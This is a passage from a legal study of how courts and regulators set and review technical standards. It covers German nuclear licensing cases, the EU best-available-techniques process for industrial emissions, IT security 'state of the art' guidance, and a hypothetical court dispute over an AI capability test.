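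The Schleswig-Holsteinisches Oberverwaltungsgericht (2013), the court in Schleswig, applied this reasoning to Brunsbüttel and annulled the licence on 19 June 2013. It found that the authority could have made a rough estimate for the A380. Lufthansa had ordered 15 of the aircraft in December 2001, and magazines had described its weight and the position of its fuel tanks months before the licence. The authority could have asked the manufacturer for missing figures, or calculated several variants and used the worst. Instead it relied on a single sentence from an expert working group, which expected a larger aircraft to spread its impact over a wider area. The court held that this sentence only gave a reason for not investigating the A380.

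The judges did not find that an A380 would destroy the building, and they did not need to. A court that discovers a gap in the regulator's inquiry may not fill it with its own assessment, because Wyhl gives that responsibility to the executive. It must annul the licence, unless the gap obviously made no difference or the authority closes it during the proceedings. Deference to the regulator can therefore require a court to annul a licence even though the plant may be safe.

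The ruling became final in January 2015. By 2013 the store held nine casks, and they stayed there because the state's nuclear supervisor tolerated the storage.

### Later cases and the 2021 amendment

The Federal Administrative Court reached a different result on deliberate air crashes in *Decommissioning and dismantling licence under atomic energy law* (2021), which concerned the Isar 1 plant in Bavaria. An environmental association objected that the licence did not protect new storage areas for low- and medium-level radioactive material from such a crash. The authority had classed the crash as residual risk because the material could do comparatively little harm and was hardly a symbolic target, and the court accepted this. This reasoning concerned how dangerous an attack would be, unlike most of the reasons for leaving out the A380.

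In the same year, parliament codified the margin of assessment in a new section 44 of the Atomic Energy Act, but only for protection against sabotage, terrorism and other interference by third parties. For ordinary accidents, the margin still comes from case law. The environment ministry expected no extra costs for the states because, according to its draft of the bill, *Siebzehntes Gesetz zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (BMU, 2020), the change only turned their existing practice into statute.

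Posser, a lawyer who gave evidence to parliament's environment committee, said the bill worked in three steps. It first defines the attacks that a plant must withstand. It then requires guidelines to set out protective measures. Finally, the required protection "is given" if the authority judges that it is, which Posser called a legal fiction. Posser still thought a codified solution was overdue. The committee changed section 44 only slightly, and the Bundestag passed the bill on 10 June 2021.

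The Bundestag committee's report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht* (2021), gives two aims: to let courts reach a final decision even when they cannot see all the files, and to avoid constitutional risks. The second aim responds to doubt about whether a margin of assessment can ever exist without a basis in statute. The Constitutional Court had not settled that question, as the Schleswig court noted in the Brunsbüttel judgment.

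The Greens saw the bill as a reaction to the Brunsbüttel defeat and objected that it would mean the authority was always right. They and the liberal FDP wanted the trial judges to read the secret files without showing them to the claimants. The governing parties had promised such a procedure in their 2018 coalition agreement, but the committee did not adopt it.

Courts will probably not adopt a literal reading of section 44, which would leave them almost nothing to check. In the Unterweser judgment, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht derived its minimum level of review from Article 19(4) of the constitution, which an ordinary statute cannot override.

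### The Red Kites order

Courts outside nuclear law also decide cases involving questions that science has not settled. Two companies wanted to build wind turbines, and the authorities refused permits because they expected the rotors to kill red kites, a protected bird of prey. The law prohibits such projects if they significantly increase the risk to the birds. The administrative courts found that ecologists had no generally accepted method for assessing that risk, and therefore allowed the authorities a "prerogative of assessment". The companies complained that this violated their right to full review.

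The Federal Constitutional Court dismissed the complaints in October 2018, mainly because the companies had not argued in the lower courts that an accepted method existed. It also explained the limited review differently, attributing it to the limits of current knowledge rather than to any privilege of the authority. When nobody can say which answer is correct, a judge's guess would be no better than the authority's. Once a court has examined the matter as far as current knowledge allows, it may therefore rely on the authority's view if that view is plausible, and it does not have to commission new research.

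This limit is narrower than the margin in nuclear law. Whether an accepted method exists is a factual question that the court reviews in full, with experts if necessary. If one approach has prevailed and others are no longer tenable, the authority must use it. If none has, the court still checks that the authority's method is tenable, that its facts are right and that it followed the correct procedure. The authority's view prevails only when both sides have tenable methods. The limit also disappears as knowledge improves, while the nuclear margin would remain.

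The court also warned parliament that, where fundamental rights are at stake, it may not permanently leave authorities and courts in a "vacuum of scientific knowledge". In the longer term it must make sure that standards exist, at least in an ordinance, for example by setting up expert bodies. Otherwise private specialists would gain uncontrolled influence over public decisions, and different authorities would apply the same law differently. Parliament responded in 2022 by writing distances into the Federal Nature Conservation Act. A turbine less than 500 metres from a red kite's nest now normally counts as a significantly higher risk to the birds, and one more than 3,500 metres away does not. Courts have to apply these distances even if biologists dispute them.

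### Review by the EU courts

Disputes about the AI Act's evaluation clause will mostly follow EU rules instead. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so a provider must challenge its decisions before the General Court and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. When the Commission makes complex technical assessments, these courts look for a manifest error, a misuse of powers or a clear excess of discretion. As in Wyhl, they do not replace the Commission's assessment with their own.

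In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the Court of Justice held that an institution given discretion must in return examine all relevant aspects of a case carefully and impartially, hear the person concerned and give adequate reasons. The university had imported an electron microscope from Japan and wanted an exemption from customs duty, which was available only if no European manufacturer made an equivalent instrument. On the advice of an expert group, the Commission decided that one did. The Court declared the decision invalid because the Commission had not heard the university or adequately explained its decision, and could not show that its experts knew the scientific fields in which researchers would use the microscope.

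*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) shows how much discretion a regulator has once it has assessed the scientific evidence. The Council had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster, because bacteria might become resistant and endanger people. The EU's scientific committee had not considered the evidence sufficient for a ban, but the General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, upheld the ban. It held that EU institutions may act before a risk is certain, though not on a purely hypothetical risk, and may depart from their scientific advisers if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

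The courts apply the "manifest error" test more strictly than its name suggests. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice said that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes all the relevant data and can support the conclusion. Because the test covers missing data, a regulator that ignored an aircraft as well known as the A380 would probably have lost at the Court of Justice too.

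For fines, however, the AI Act gives the Court of Justice of the European Union, which includes the General Court, unlimited jurisdiction, so the judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine according to their own view of what is appropriate. In *Galp* (2016), a competition case, the Court of Justice made clear that this power covers the amount of the fine and not the finding that the company broke the law.

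### A dispute over an AI test

Suppose a provider tests whether its model can break into computer networks. It gives the model basic tools and ten attempts at each task, and the model fails. The AI Office repeats the test with better tools and a hundred attempts, and the model succeeds. The office decides that the provider's test did not reflect the state of the art and imposes a fine. The provider replies that a hundred attempts are unrealistic and that experts disagree about how many a tester should allow.

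Under the full review that Article 19(4) normally requires, the court would appoint experts and decide for itself whether ten attempts were enough. This would give the provider the best chance of winning on the technical point. Judges would also have to decide a question that the field has not settled.

Under Wyhl, a court would uphold the office's choice of a hundred attempts unless it was arbitrary. The provider would have to challenge the inquiry behind that choice. If the provider had submitted evidence that the extra attempts let the model succeed through a flaw in the test, and the office never examined that evidence, the court would set the decision aside even if the office was right about the model.

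Under the Red Kites approach, a court would first consider whether testers had settled on a method. If they had, and the office had used one that was no longer tenable, the provider would win. If the office's method and the provider's were both tenable, the office would win, but only until testers agreed on one. The EU would also eventually have to set a standard instead of leaving the office to decide every case on its own.

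The General Court's approach would be closest to *Wyhl*, and it would emphasize expertise and reasons, as in *Technische Universität München* and *Pfizer*. The office would need staff or advisers who understand this kind of test, and it would have to explain why the provider's ten attempts were too few. If it did both, the finding would probably survive. The provider could still ask the judges to reduce the fine on the ground that testers had disagreed at the time, and the judges would not have to defer to the office on that point.

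The AI Office will face far fewer claims that it demanded too little than claims that it demanded too much. At Brunsbüttel, a resident sued because the authority had demanded too little. In the EU courts, people can usually challenge a Commission decision addressed to someone else only if it affects them in a way that sets them apart from everyone else. A member of the public who thinks the office accepted a weak test would seldom meet that condition.

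## How EU emissions law settles what the best available techniques are

If courts mostly accept a regulator's technical judgment, it matters how the regulator reaches it. The EU has a fixed procedure for pollution from large industrial plants. States, companies and environmental groups compare what existing plants achieve, and the Commission turns the results into emission ranges that authorities in every member state must apply when they issue permits. According to Linklaters' *ESG Quick Guide* (2026), the law covers about 75,000 installations, in sectors such as energy, metals, chemicals and paper.

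The legal standard is the best available techniques (BAT). Each BAT reference document (BREF) records what they are for one sector. Both terms come from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2010/75/EU* (2024), usually called the Industrial Emissions Directive, which the EU substantially revised in 2024.

### What "best", "available" and "techniques" mean

Article 3 defines "best available techniques" (BAT) as the most effective and advanced stage in the development of industrial activities and methods of operation. That stage must indicate that particular techniques are suitable in practice as a basis for permit limits. The article then defines "best", "available" and "techniques" separately.

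"Techniques" covers both the technology and how people design, build, maintain, operate and decommission the installation, so it includes a steelworks' maintenance schedule as well as its furnace.

The word "available" excludes the most techniques. A technique is available only if it has been developed on a scale that allows the sector to use it under economically and technically viable conditions. It can be one that nobody in the EU uses or produces, as long as the operator has reasonable access to it. A process used only in Japanese cement works can therefore be BAT for a Spanish one, though a process that a competitor keeps secret probably can't be, because other operators lack reasonable access to it.

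The "best" techniques are those most effective at achieving a high level of protection for the environment as a whole. Since 2024 the definition has expressly included protection of human health and the climate. Cost matters only in deciding whether a technique is "available". On a literal reading, an authority first rules out techniques the sector could not viably use, then chooses the most effective of the rest, even if a slightly less effective one is much cheaper.

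The directive has a separate category, "emerging techniques", for novel techniques that are not ready. If developed commercially, they would protect health and the environment better than existing BAT, or equally well at lower cost. The directive does not apply to research, development or the testing of new processes, so companies have some freedom to try them.

BAT is close to the middle German level. Both are based on advanced methods that work in practice, even if most of an industry has not yet adopted them. Annex III of the directive, *Criteria for determining best available techniques*, lists several of the same criteria as the German annex. It also lists comparable processes "tried with success on an industrial scale".

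The two standards may differ slightly in how much proof they require. Marburger thought experimental trials could be enough for the middle level, while BAT requires that a technique has been developed on a scale the sector can use. A filter with excellent trial results might therefore meet the middle level in Germany but still count as an emerging technique under EU law. The standards differ more clearly in who decides. A German authority applying the middle level has to resolve the experts' disputes itself, whereas the EU usually determines BAT once for a whole sector.

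### The Seville process

The work takes place at the European Bureau for Research on Industrial Transformation and Emissions (EU-BRITE), a Commission office in Seville. A technical working group prepares each document. According to EU-BRITE, a group usually has more than 100 experts and takes several years. Its members come from national governments, the industries concerned and environmental organisations, and the European Chemicals Agency now takes part too. The group follows the stages set out in *Commission Implementing Decision 2012/119/EU* (2012).

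Members begin by sending the bureau a "wish list" of what the document should cover. They then hold a kick-off meeting to agree on the document's scope and the data they need. This meeting matters because the group can hardly set an emission range later for a pollutant on which it never collected figures.

Operators then fill in questionnaires about individual plants. They report the plant's emissions as short-term and long-term averages, the techniques it uses and what they cost, and how much energy, water and raw material it consumes. They must also give the reference conditions for each emission figure, such as the oxygen content of the gas, so that figures from different plants are comparable.

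The bureau's staff write a draft from these data, the members comment on it, and the group settles the conclusions at a final meeting. The staff look for consensus, but a member who still disagrees can register a "split view". The bureau records it in the document if the member has supported it in time with sound technical, environmental or economic reasons. A split view does not block the document, but it shows the states where the evidence is in dispute before they vote.

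A wider forum of states, industry and environmental groups has six months after the final meeting to give its opinion, which the Commission must publish and take into account. A committee of member states then votes on the BAT conclusions, the part of the document that sets out the techniques and their emission levels. The Commission then adopts the conclusions as a binding decision.

The rest of the reference document remains descriptive. The European electricity industry association Eurelectric (2024) notes that under the previous law the process led to "mere BREFs guidance documents". The conclusions are now the legal reference for every permit, so the industry has much more at stake in their wording.

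The conclusions bind mainly through the "emission levels associated with the best available techniques", the range of emissions that plants achieve in normal operation when they use BAT. They do not require an operator to install a particular device. The group works out the range from the questionnaires without a formula, by comparing the plants' results, checking which plants really use BAT, and arguing about where the range should end. The upper end usually matters most to industry, because plants above it have to invest, obtain an exception or close.

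### Nitrogen oxides from a coal-fired power station

Coal-fired power stations produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and contribute to acid rain. An operator can fit burners that form less of these gases. It can also inject ammonia into the flue gas and pass the mixture over a catalyst, which turns most of the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The catalyst cuts emissions more than the burners do, but it costs more, and some of the ammonia may escape through the chimney. Under the directive, this escape is a cross-media effect, which the group has to weigh before it calls a technique "best".

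The directive sets a limit of 200 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per cubic metre of flue gas for existing coal-fired stations with a thermal input above 300 megawatts. The BAT conclusions for large combustion plants are stricter. For stations of that size that burn pulverised hard coal, they set a yearly average range of 65 to 150 milligrams for existing stations and 65 to 85 for new ones.

Suppose an existing station measures a yearly average of 120 milligrams, in flue gas that contains 9% oxygen. This looks comfortably inside the range. But the range refers to gas with 6% oxygen, and extra air has diluted this station's gas. The conclusions give a formula for the correction:

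*E*ᵣ = *E*ₘ × (21 − *O*ᵣ) / (21 − *O*ₘ)

Here *E*ₘ is the measured concentration, *O*ₘ the measured percentage of oxygen, *O*ᵣ the reference percentage, and *E*ᵣ the corrected concentration; 21 is roughly the percentage of oxygen in ordinary air. The station's result is 120 × 15/12 = 150 milligrams, the top of the range.

Until the 2024 revision, the authority could set the permit limit at 150, and authorities mostly chose the lenient end of a range. Article 15(3) now requires them to set the strictest limit that the installation can achieve by applying BAT. The operator has to analyse whether the station could get down to 65 and demonstrate the best overall performance the station can achieve. If a catalyst would reliably bring this furnace down to 90, the limit should be 90. A more modern station might get a limit of 70 under the same conclusions.

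### Deadlines and exceptions

Once the EU publishes new conclusions for an installation's main activity, the national authority has four years to review the permit, update it where necessary and make sure the plant complies. The operator therefore has to finish any rebuilding within the same four years.

An authority may allow emissions above the range only if meeting it would cost disproportionately more than the environmental benefit is worth. The disproportionate cost must result from the plant's location, local environmental conditions or technical characteristics. A power station with no room for a catalyst might qualify, but not one whose owner is simply short of money. The authority must give its reasons in an annex to the permit and reassess the exception at least every four years. The permitted emissions may never exceed the fixed limits in the directive's own annexes, so the station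 in the example could not be allowed more than 200 milligrams on any of these grounds.

Cost matters at two stages of this arrangement. The working group considers what the sector can afford when determining BAT, and the authority considers whether a particular plant faces unusual costs when deciding on a request for an exception. German law, as described earlier, includes what the sector can afford in its definition of the middle level and leaves less room there for the costs of a particular plant.

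The directive also lets authorities relax limits for three months during a serious shortage of energy or essential materials, with one extension of up to three more months. They may also set stricter conditions than BAT would achieve. They must require additional measures if BAT is not enough to meet an environmental quality standard, such as one for the air in a valley with several factories.

If no BAT conclusions cover an activity, the authority determines BAT itself after consulting the operator. It must do much the same work as a German authority at the middle level, without the data from a hundred other plants.

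### The age of the documents

The process is slow. The working group for large combustion plants held its kick-off meeting in October 2011. The Commission adopted the conclusions in July 2017, and existing plants had until August 2021 to comply, almost ten years after the group began. For ceramics, EU-BRITE's list *BAT reference documents* dates the report of the kick-off meeting to February 2021 and the formal draft to April 2026. The new ceramics conclusions still have to go through the forum and the committee.

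Twenty-two of the 34 finished documents on the list have binding conclusions. Thirteen of those 22 are more than eight years old, although the directive now sets a goal of reviewing each document every eight years. The conclusions for steel and glass date from March 2012. EU-BRITE's *BREF News* (2026) records that the steel group resumed work on 6 March 2026, 14 years later. Another 11 documents are older than the 2010 directive and have no binding conclusions. The oldest, on industrial cooling, dates from December 2001.

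The dates on the list can also make conclusions look newer than they are. The combustion conclusions are dated December 2021, but the Commission had only readopted the 2017 text after losing a court case. Their content is therefore more than nine years old, and the plant data behind it are older.

Old conclusions do less harm where the technology changes slowly. Authorities also don't have to wait for new ones. They must keep up with developments in BAT, and they can base a permit on a technique that the conclusions don't describe. But the authority then has to make the technical case itself, against an operator who knows the plant better. I expect few to try unless a supplier or a neighbouring plant has already made that case.

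### What the 2024 revision changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/1785* (2024) introduced the rule on the strictest achievable limit. It also capped the exchange of information on each document at four years, which would have shortened the work on combustion plants by well over a year. Conclusions now cover resource use as well as pollution, with binding limits on water use.

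Emerging techniques have a larger role too. The conclusions can now state the emission levels that plants achieve with them. A new Innovation Centre for Industrial Transformation and Emissions (INCITE) collects and analyses information on new technologies, and its findings will be used in the reference documents. *Updated Industrial Emissions Directive* (2026), a guide by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, advises companies to follow the centre's publications to anticipate future requirements. Under the new German rules, an existing plant undergoing a deep transformation can get up to eight years instead of four to meet new limits. This gives its operator a reason to wait for a much better technique instead of buying a slightly better filter now.

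By December 2026 the EU had carried out only part of this. Member states had until 1 July 2026 to write the revision into national law. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) reports that none of the 27 had told the Commission by the deadline that it had fully done so, and that the Commission sent all of them formal letters in September. Germany's act took effect in October and its ordinance on 25 November.

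The Commission also had until 1 July to update its rules for drawing up reference documents. According to EU-BRITE, the states' committee approved the draft on 13 July. *Industriutslippsdirektivet (IED)* (2026), an entry in the Norwegian guide to EU legislation Europalov, still listed it as a draft when last updated in October. The Commission has proposed dropping some of the new duties, including the duty of operators to write plans describing their path to climate neutrality. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) sets out the position the member states agreed on in June.

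### Who controls the data

The process depends on figures from the companies it regulates. Emission figures are fairly easy to check, because operators must report their monitoring results to the authority at least once a year. Costs are harder to check. An operator knows what a catalyst would cost at its own plant, and it gains if the working group accepts a high estimate.

Confidentiality adds to this advantage. Commercially sensitive information goes to the Commission and, under a confidentiality agreement, to public officials. Environmental groups normally receive it without the names of the plants. They get the full version only if the information exchange would not work otherwise, and only after signing a confidentiality agreement too. Without the names, it is hard to find out whether a plant's high emissions come from an unavoidable technical problem or poor maintenance.

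But companies do not all want the same result. An operator that has already bought a catalyst gains if its competitors have to buy one too, and equipment makers want limits that require their products. These competing interests probably protect the process better than the confidentiality rules, but they help only where at least one company has already invested.

The two sides also disagree about what the figures are for. Eurelectric wants emission levels that are technically and economically achievable, and permits that take account of each plant's circumstances. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, calls for a "forward-looking approach" in its *Proposals for an EU BREF Process fit for the 2050 goals* (2024). Basing the process on questionnaire data from existing plants favours Eurelectric's position, because no such data exists for plants that have not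 been built.

### Poland's challenge

Poland took the combustion conclusions to court in 2017. It argued that the Commission had based the ranges for nitrogen oxides, mercury and hydrogen chloride on incorrect and unrepresentative data, according to *BAT conclusions for large combustion plants annulled*, an account of the case by the law firm CMS. Bulgaria and Hungary supported Poland, while Belgium, France and Sweden sided with the Commission.

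Poland also objected to the vote. Until 31 March 2017, the EU treaties let any state ask for a vote under the older Nice rules, which gave each country a fixed number of votes. Poland had asked for this, but the committee voted in April under the newer Lisbon rules, which count countries and their populations. In *Poland v Commission* (2021), the EU General Court annulled the conclusions because of the voting rules and did not examine the data.

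The victory changed very little for power stations. The court kept the conclusions in effect for up to twelve months to allow time for a replacement, as the European Commission told the states' committee. The 17 August 2021 deadline for existing plants also stood, according to the EEB's *EU air pollution rules for Large Combustion Plants remain valid* (2021). Agence Europe's *Emissions from large combustion plants, Commission has adopted a new decision* (2022) dates the replacement, which kept the same ranges, to 30 December 2021.

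The case therefore leaves open how closely the EU courts would examine the way an emission range was derived from plant data. Under the case law on complex technical assessments, a state would need to show a manifest error, such as the group leaving out a whole type of boiler. An objection that the upper end of the range should have been 160 instead of 150 would almost certainly fail.

### Whether emissions fell

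Sulphur dioxide emissions from the EU's large combustion plants have fallen by more than three quarters since 2004. It is hard to say how much of this decline the Seville process caused. Earlier directives had set fixed limits, and many coal-fired stations closed as carbon prices rose and wind and solar power became cheaper. The binding conclusions applied to existing combustion plants only from August 2021, after most of the decline had occurred.

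Comparing emissions per tonne of product in sectors whose conclusions took effect in different years would give better evidence. If emissions per tonne fell at glassworks soon after their deadline but not at ceramics factories, which have no binding conclusions, the conclusions would be a likely cause. Total industrial emissions can also fall because a coal mine closes or a recession hits, so the total can't be used to isolate the effect of the conclusions.

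In *Europe's industrial transformation* (October 2026), the European Environment Agency sees the main challenge now as deploying low-carbon and circular technologies at scale, more than developing new ones. The Seville process is designed to spread proven techniques. But the agency also thinks wider use depends on affordable clean energy and suitable infrastructure, which emission ranges can't provide.

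### Conditions for a process of this kind

The Seville process can set a credible range because it compares many similar plants. If thirty stations burn similar coal in similar boilers and ten of them emit half as much as the rest, the operators of the other twenty have to explain the difference. With only three stations, the "best" technique might be whatever one company happened to choose, and readers could identify the companies even if their names were removed from the data.

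The participants also agree on what they are measuring. Industry and environmental groups may argue for years about whether a limit should be 85 or 150 milligrams per cubic metre at 6% oxygen, but both know what that unit means. An authority can later use the same unit to check compliance with the permit. Without an agreed unit, the participants would have to settle what counts as a good result before they could compare any plants.

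The data come from plants in ordinary operation, often over a whole year, and include days when the coal was poor or the catalyst was wearing out. A manufacturer's short demonstration would show what a technique can do under favourable conditions, which may be much better than what an operator can sustain.

Finally, the technology has to change slowly enough for the results to stay useful. A coal boiler built in 2011 had changed little by 2021, when the limits took effect. If operators replaced their boilers every few months, as AI developers do with their models, the boilers described in the questionnaires would no longer be in use by the time the committee voted.

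## How the state of the art is determined in IT security law

A process like the one in Seville would be hard to run for IT security. The field has no unit comparable to milligrams per cubic metre, and a protective measure such as an encryption method, unlike a catalyst, can become useless overnight if someone publishes a way to break it. Most companies therefore have to work out the state of the art for their own systems. They can draw on a guideline from a German industry association, on standards that an authority has approved and, in some sectors, on detailed EU rules.

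### How strictly the laws bind

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, treats the state of the art as one factor among several. Article 32, which the Court of Justice reproduces in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), requires appropriate security measures "taking into account the state of the art, the costs of implementation" and the risk to the people concerned. The duty falls mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used. Because cost and risk also count, a dentist may do without the round-the-clock monitoring centre that a bank needs, provided the remaining protection suits the risk. But the dentist must still look at what measures are available in order to take them into account.

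NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity in important sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing, has a similar rule. Its Article 21 requires companies to ensure security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, cost and, where applicable, relevant standards.

German law is worded more strictly. Section 8a of the old BSI Act, named after the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), provided that operators of critical infrastructure "should comply" with the state of the art. A new BSI Act replaced it in December 2025, as RAK LAW's *NIS2 & Lieferkettensicherheit* (2026) notes, and covers many more companies (the government expected about 14,500). Section 30 of the bill for the new Act, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie* (2025), keeps the formula that security measures *sollen* (should) comply with the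 state of the art. The same sentence provides that they *müssen* (must) address all types of hazard, so the drafters chose the weaker verb deliberately.

German lawyers usually read "should" in a statute as binding except in unusual cases. A company that falls short of the state of the art therefore needs a special reason under German law, while under the GDPR an ordinary weighing of cost and risk may be enough. Germany can go further than NIS2 because the directive sets only a minimum.

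The two approaches differ less in practice than in wording. Section 30 requires only proportionate measures, which a company determines by considering its exposure to risk, its size, the cost, and the likelihood and severity of an incident. This is more lenient than the Immission Control Act, under which an operator's own finances do not count. The company must also document that it has met the duty under Section 30.

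Operators of critical facilities have less room to argue that a measure is disproportionate. Under section 31 of the bill, more demanding measures still count as proportionate for them unless the effort is out of proportion to the consequences of a failure. A small waterworks that supplies a large city can therefore hardly cite its size as a reason to do less. These operators must also run systems that detect attacks, and those systems should comply with the state of the art too.

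None of these laws defines the phrase for IT security, and none names the products or methods that satisfy it.

### TeleTrusT's two scales

TeleTrusT, the German IT security association, set up a task force on the question in 2015, when the duty in section 8a was new, and published its first guideline in 2016. According to slides by a contributing firm, UNINET's *TeleTrusT Handreichung Stand der Technik zur Umsetzung zukunftsfähiger Sicherheitskonzepte* (2025), the association has cooperated with the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA on the guideline since 2019. ENISA's *What is "state of the art" in IT security?* recommends the guideline to companies in all EU countries but adds that it does not replace technical or legal advice.

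The guideline has no legal force, but Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025) reports that people often cite it in audits, procurement and supervision. The paper also predicts that authorities and courts will rely on the guideline when they assess security under the GDPR.

TeleTrusT (2023) defines the state of the art as the best performance of a security measure "available on the market" for achieving the security that the law requires. To decide whether a measure qualifies, the task force rates it on two scales, one for how far experts recognise it and one for how far it has been proven in practice. Each scale has several questions with three possible answers, which correspond roughly to the three levels in Kalkar. The assessor must justify every answer. Each answer is worth points, and the averages on the two scales determine the measure's position on a chart.

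Someone submits a description of the measure on a standard form, and security experts rate it anonymously on an online platform. A panel then discusses the ratings and agrees on a classification. If the panel rejects a contribution, it tells the author why, and the author can revise and resubmit it.

A measure moves across the chart as it ages, starting at the highest level, which TeleTrusT calls "existing scientific knowledge and research". It enters the middle level when a company launches it on the market, and moves towards the recognised rules of technology as more companies adopt it and committees write standards for it. TeleTrusT considers the first boundary fairly easy to find, because a launch has a date, but the second is much vaguer. UNINET's slides place multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, at the middle level. In a constructed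 example, they place cryptography designed to resist quantum computers just short of that level.

Finally, experts may stop recognising a measure because attackers have broken it or its manufacturer no longer supports it, even though shops still sell it. TeleTrusT's *Handreichung Stand der Technik* (2018), an earlier German edition, listed only the first three stages. The 2023 edition added this fourth stage and advised companies to stop using such measures.

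TeleTrusT published a revised edition in German in June 2025. Euro Security's *TeleTrusT publishes updated guide 'State of the Art in IT Security'* (2025) announced English and Dutch versions that October. CyberCompare's *Marktkommentar #33*, a newsletter from a TeleTrusT member firm, describes the revised edition as a catalogue of about 140 pages that still classifies measures on the same two scales. The edition also covers threats to AI systems, such as manipulated training data.

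### A security key from prototype to failure

A security key shows how the scoring works. This small device logs a person in by signing a message with a secret stored inside it. The signature works only on the genuine website, so a fake login page can't capture anything useful.

The questions, points and boundaries in this example are illustrative. To score recognition, the assessor asks whether specialists know how the device works, whether they recommend it and whether published standards describe it. To score practice, the assessor asks whether companies can buy the device, how many use it and how long it has worked in ordinary operation. Each answer gets one, two or three points, and the assessor averages the points on each scale. A device is at the highest level if its practice average is below 1.5, and at the lowest level if both averages are at least 2.5. Any other device is at the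 middle level, unless its recognition average is below 1.5, in which case companies should stop using it.

| Stage | Recognition | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory prototype | 2, 1, 1 (average 1.3) | 1, 1, 1 (average 1.0) | Science and research |
| Shortly after launch | 3, 2, 2 (average 2.3) | 3, 1, 1 (average 1.7) | Middle level |
| Ten years later | 3, 3, 3 (average 3.0) | 3, 3, 2 (average 2.7) | Recognised rules |
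| After researchers copy the secret | 3, 1, 3 (average 2.3) | 3, 3, 2 (average 2.7) | Middle level by the average, but broken |

At launch, the practice score rises from 1.0 to 1.7 only because companies can now buy the device. Hardly anyone uses it yet, and nobody knows whether it will last.

The final row is more troubling because the average moves a broken device from the lowest level back to the middle one, which ranks higher in law. Researchers have found a way to copy the device's secret, so specialists no longer recommend it. But they still know how the device works, and the old standards still describe it. TeleTrusT's panel would probably notice, since it also checks whether a contribution is technically correct and up to date. A better scoring rule would let one answer exclude a measure regardless of the others.

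The panel also has to notice in time when a measure no longer works. TeleTrusT plans a new edition every two years, with smaller revisions in between. This is far quicker than the Seville process, but attackers can exploit a published flaw within days, so a company that checks only the latest edition may keep using a broken measure for months.

In the third row, TeleTrusT regards tried and standardised measures as sufficient for the objectives of the law, though at risk of being overtaken. At the middle level, however, a long record is not legally sufficient if a better method is known to work. TeleTrusT's advice to compare measures regularly with the alternatives is closer to the law.

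### Market entry and effectiveness

Companies launch security products that turn out not to work. A launch is evidence that the manufacturer expects customers, but the Immission Control Act's definition of the middle level requires that a measure's practical suitability appear assured. TeleTrusT itself describes measures at the highest level as ones whose effect nobody has yet tested in practice, and putting them on sale does not test that effect.

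The guideline partly corrects this in a separate checklist for judging products, which is much closer to the statutory definition because it requires reliable operation and successful testing in practice. But the task force doesn't use that checklist for the chart. It assumes that each measure suits its purpose, without verifying this for the individual case. It also leaves out cost, because whether a measure is economical depends on the company. The classification therefore shows how mature and well regarded a measure is, but a company has to find out for itself whether the measure works and is worth the money.

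Good evidence on that point is generally scarce. To estimate the benefits of the new BSI Act, the German government took an industry association's survey figures for the damage caused by cyberattacks and assumed that the required measures would prevent half of it. That put the savings at about €3.6 billion a year, against compliance costs of €2.3 billion a year for business. If the measures prevented only a quarter of the damage, the savings would fall to about €1.8 billion a year, less than the compliance costs.

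The choice of authors adds to the problem. Many contributors to the 2023 edition worked for companies that sell security products or services, such as genua, Hornetsecurity and secunet. Two came from CrowdStrike, a leading seller of endpoint detection software, which monitors computers for suspicious behaviour, and the guideline has a chapter on endpoint detection. The list also includes lawyers, testing laboratories, consultancies and a university, but no hospital, waterworks or other organisation that has to pay for the recommended measures.

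Vendors know their technology better than almost anyone else, and anonymous rating makes it harder to favour a colleague. But the task force lacks the opposing interests found in Seville. Although its members may disagree about whose method is better, most benefit from a longer list of recommended measures.

CyberCompare's account of the 2025 edition suggests the list is long. CyberCompare found that some recommendations go far beyond the usual requirements of cyber insurers and of ISO 27002, an international catalogue of security controls. One example is dark web monitoring, the practice of searching criminal marketplaces for a company's stolen data. CyberCompare, itself a member of the association, recommends the guideline as a useful argument for a larger security budget. But it also questions when the document helps companies decide, since each one still has to weigh cost against benefit.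 Penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a company's systems, get a single sentence.

A court or authority should treat the guideline as informed evidence from an interested party. That party's interest does not show that any particular recommendation is wrong, but the court or authority should give more weight to recommendations that independent tests support.

### Adding quality to readiness levels

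Researchers have tried to fill the gap with technology readiness levels (TRLs), a nine-step scale that NASA developed for space missions. It runs from basic research at level one, through laboratory validation at level four, to successful operation at level nine. Kumari, Schiffner and Schmitz (2022), in *SMART*, considered using such a scale to show that software meets the state of the art, and concluded that NASA's original scale was unsuitable. It measures whether a technology is ready for use, but not how well it does its job, so a lock that is easy to break could still reach level nine.

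Software is also easier to move into a new environment than a rocket part. ImageMagick began in 1987 as a tool for editing pictures on one's own computer. Websites now use it to process files that strangers upload, and by the time of the paper, people had filed more than 600 vulnerability records about it. A high readiness score from its early years would not show whether a web server can safely run it. Similarly, Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to consider the state of the art both when they plan their data processing and while they carry it out.

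Kumari and colleagues therefore proposed two scores. The first is a six-step readiness scale: idea, research, concept, trial, product and outdated. The second rates quality as negative, neutral or positive on security, risk, operating efficiency and the software's adaptability to other uses. Assessors answer yes-or-no questions and submit evidence for each answer.

The important difference from TeleTrusT is how the scores combine. The worst score within each quality characteristic determines the rating for that characteristic. A program that protects data well but relies on its users trusting a long list of suppliers gets a poor rating for security, because it scores poorly on trust. A program needs at least neutral ratings on all four characteristics to reach the trial stage and positive ratings on all four to become a product. Under these rules, the broken security key would no longer count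 as a product and would move towards "outdated", however familiar specialists were with it.

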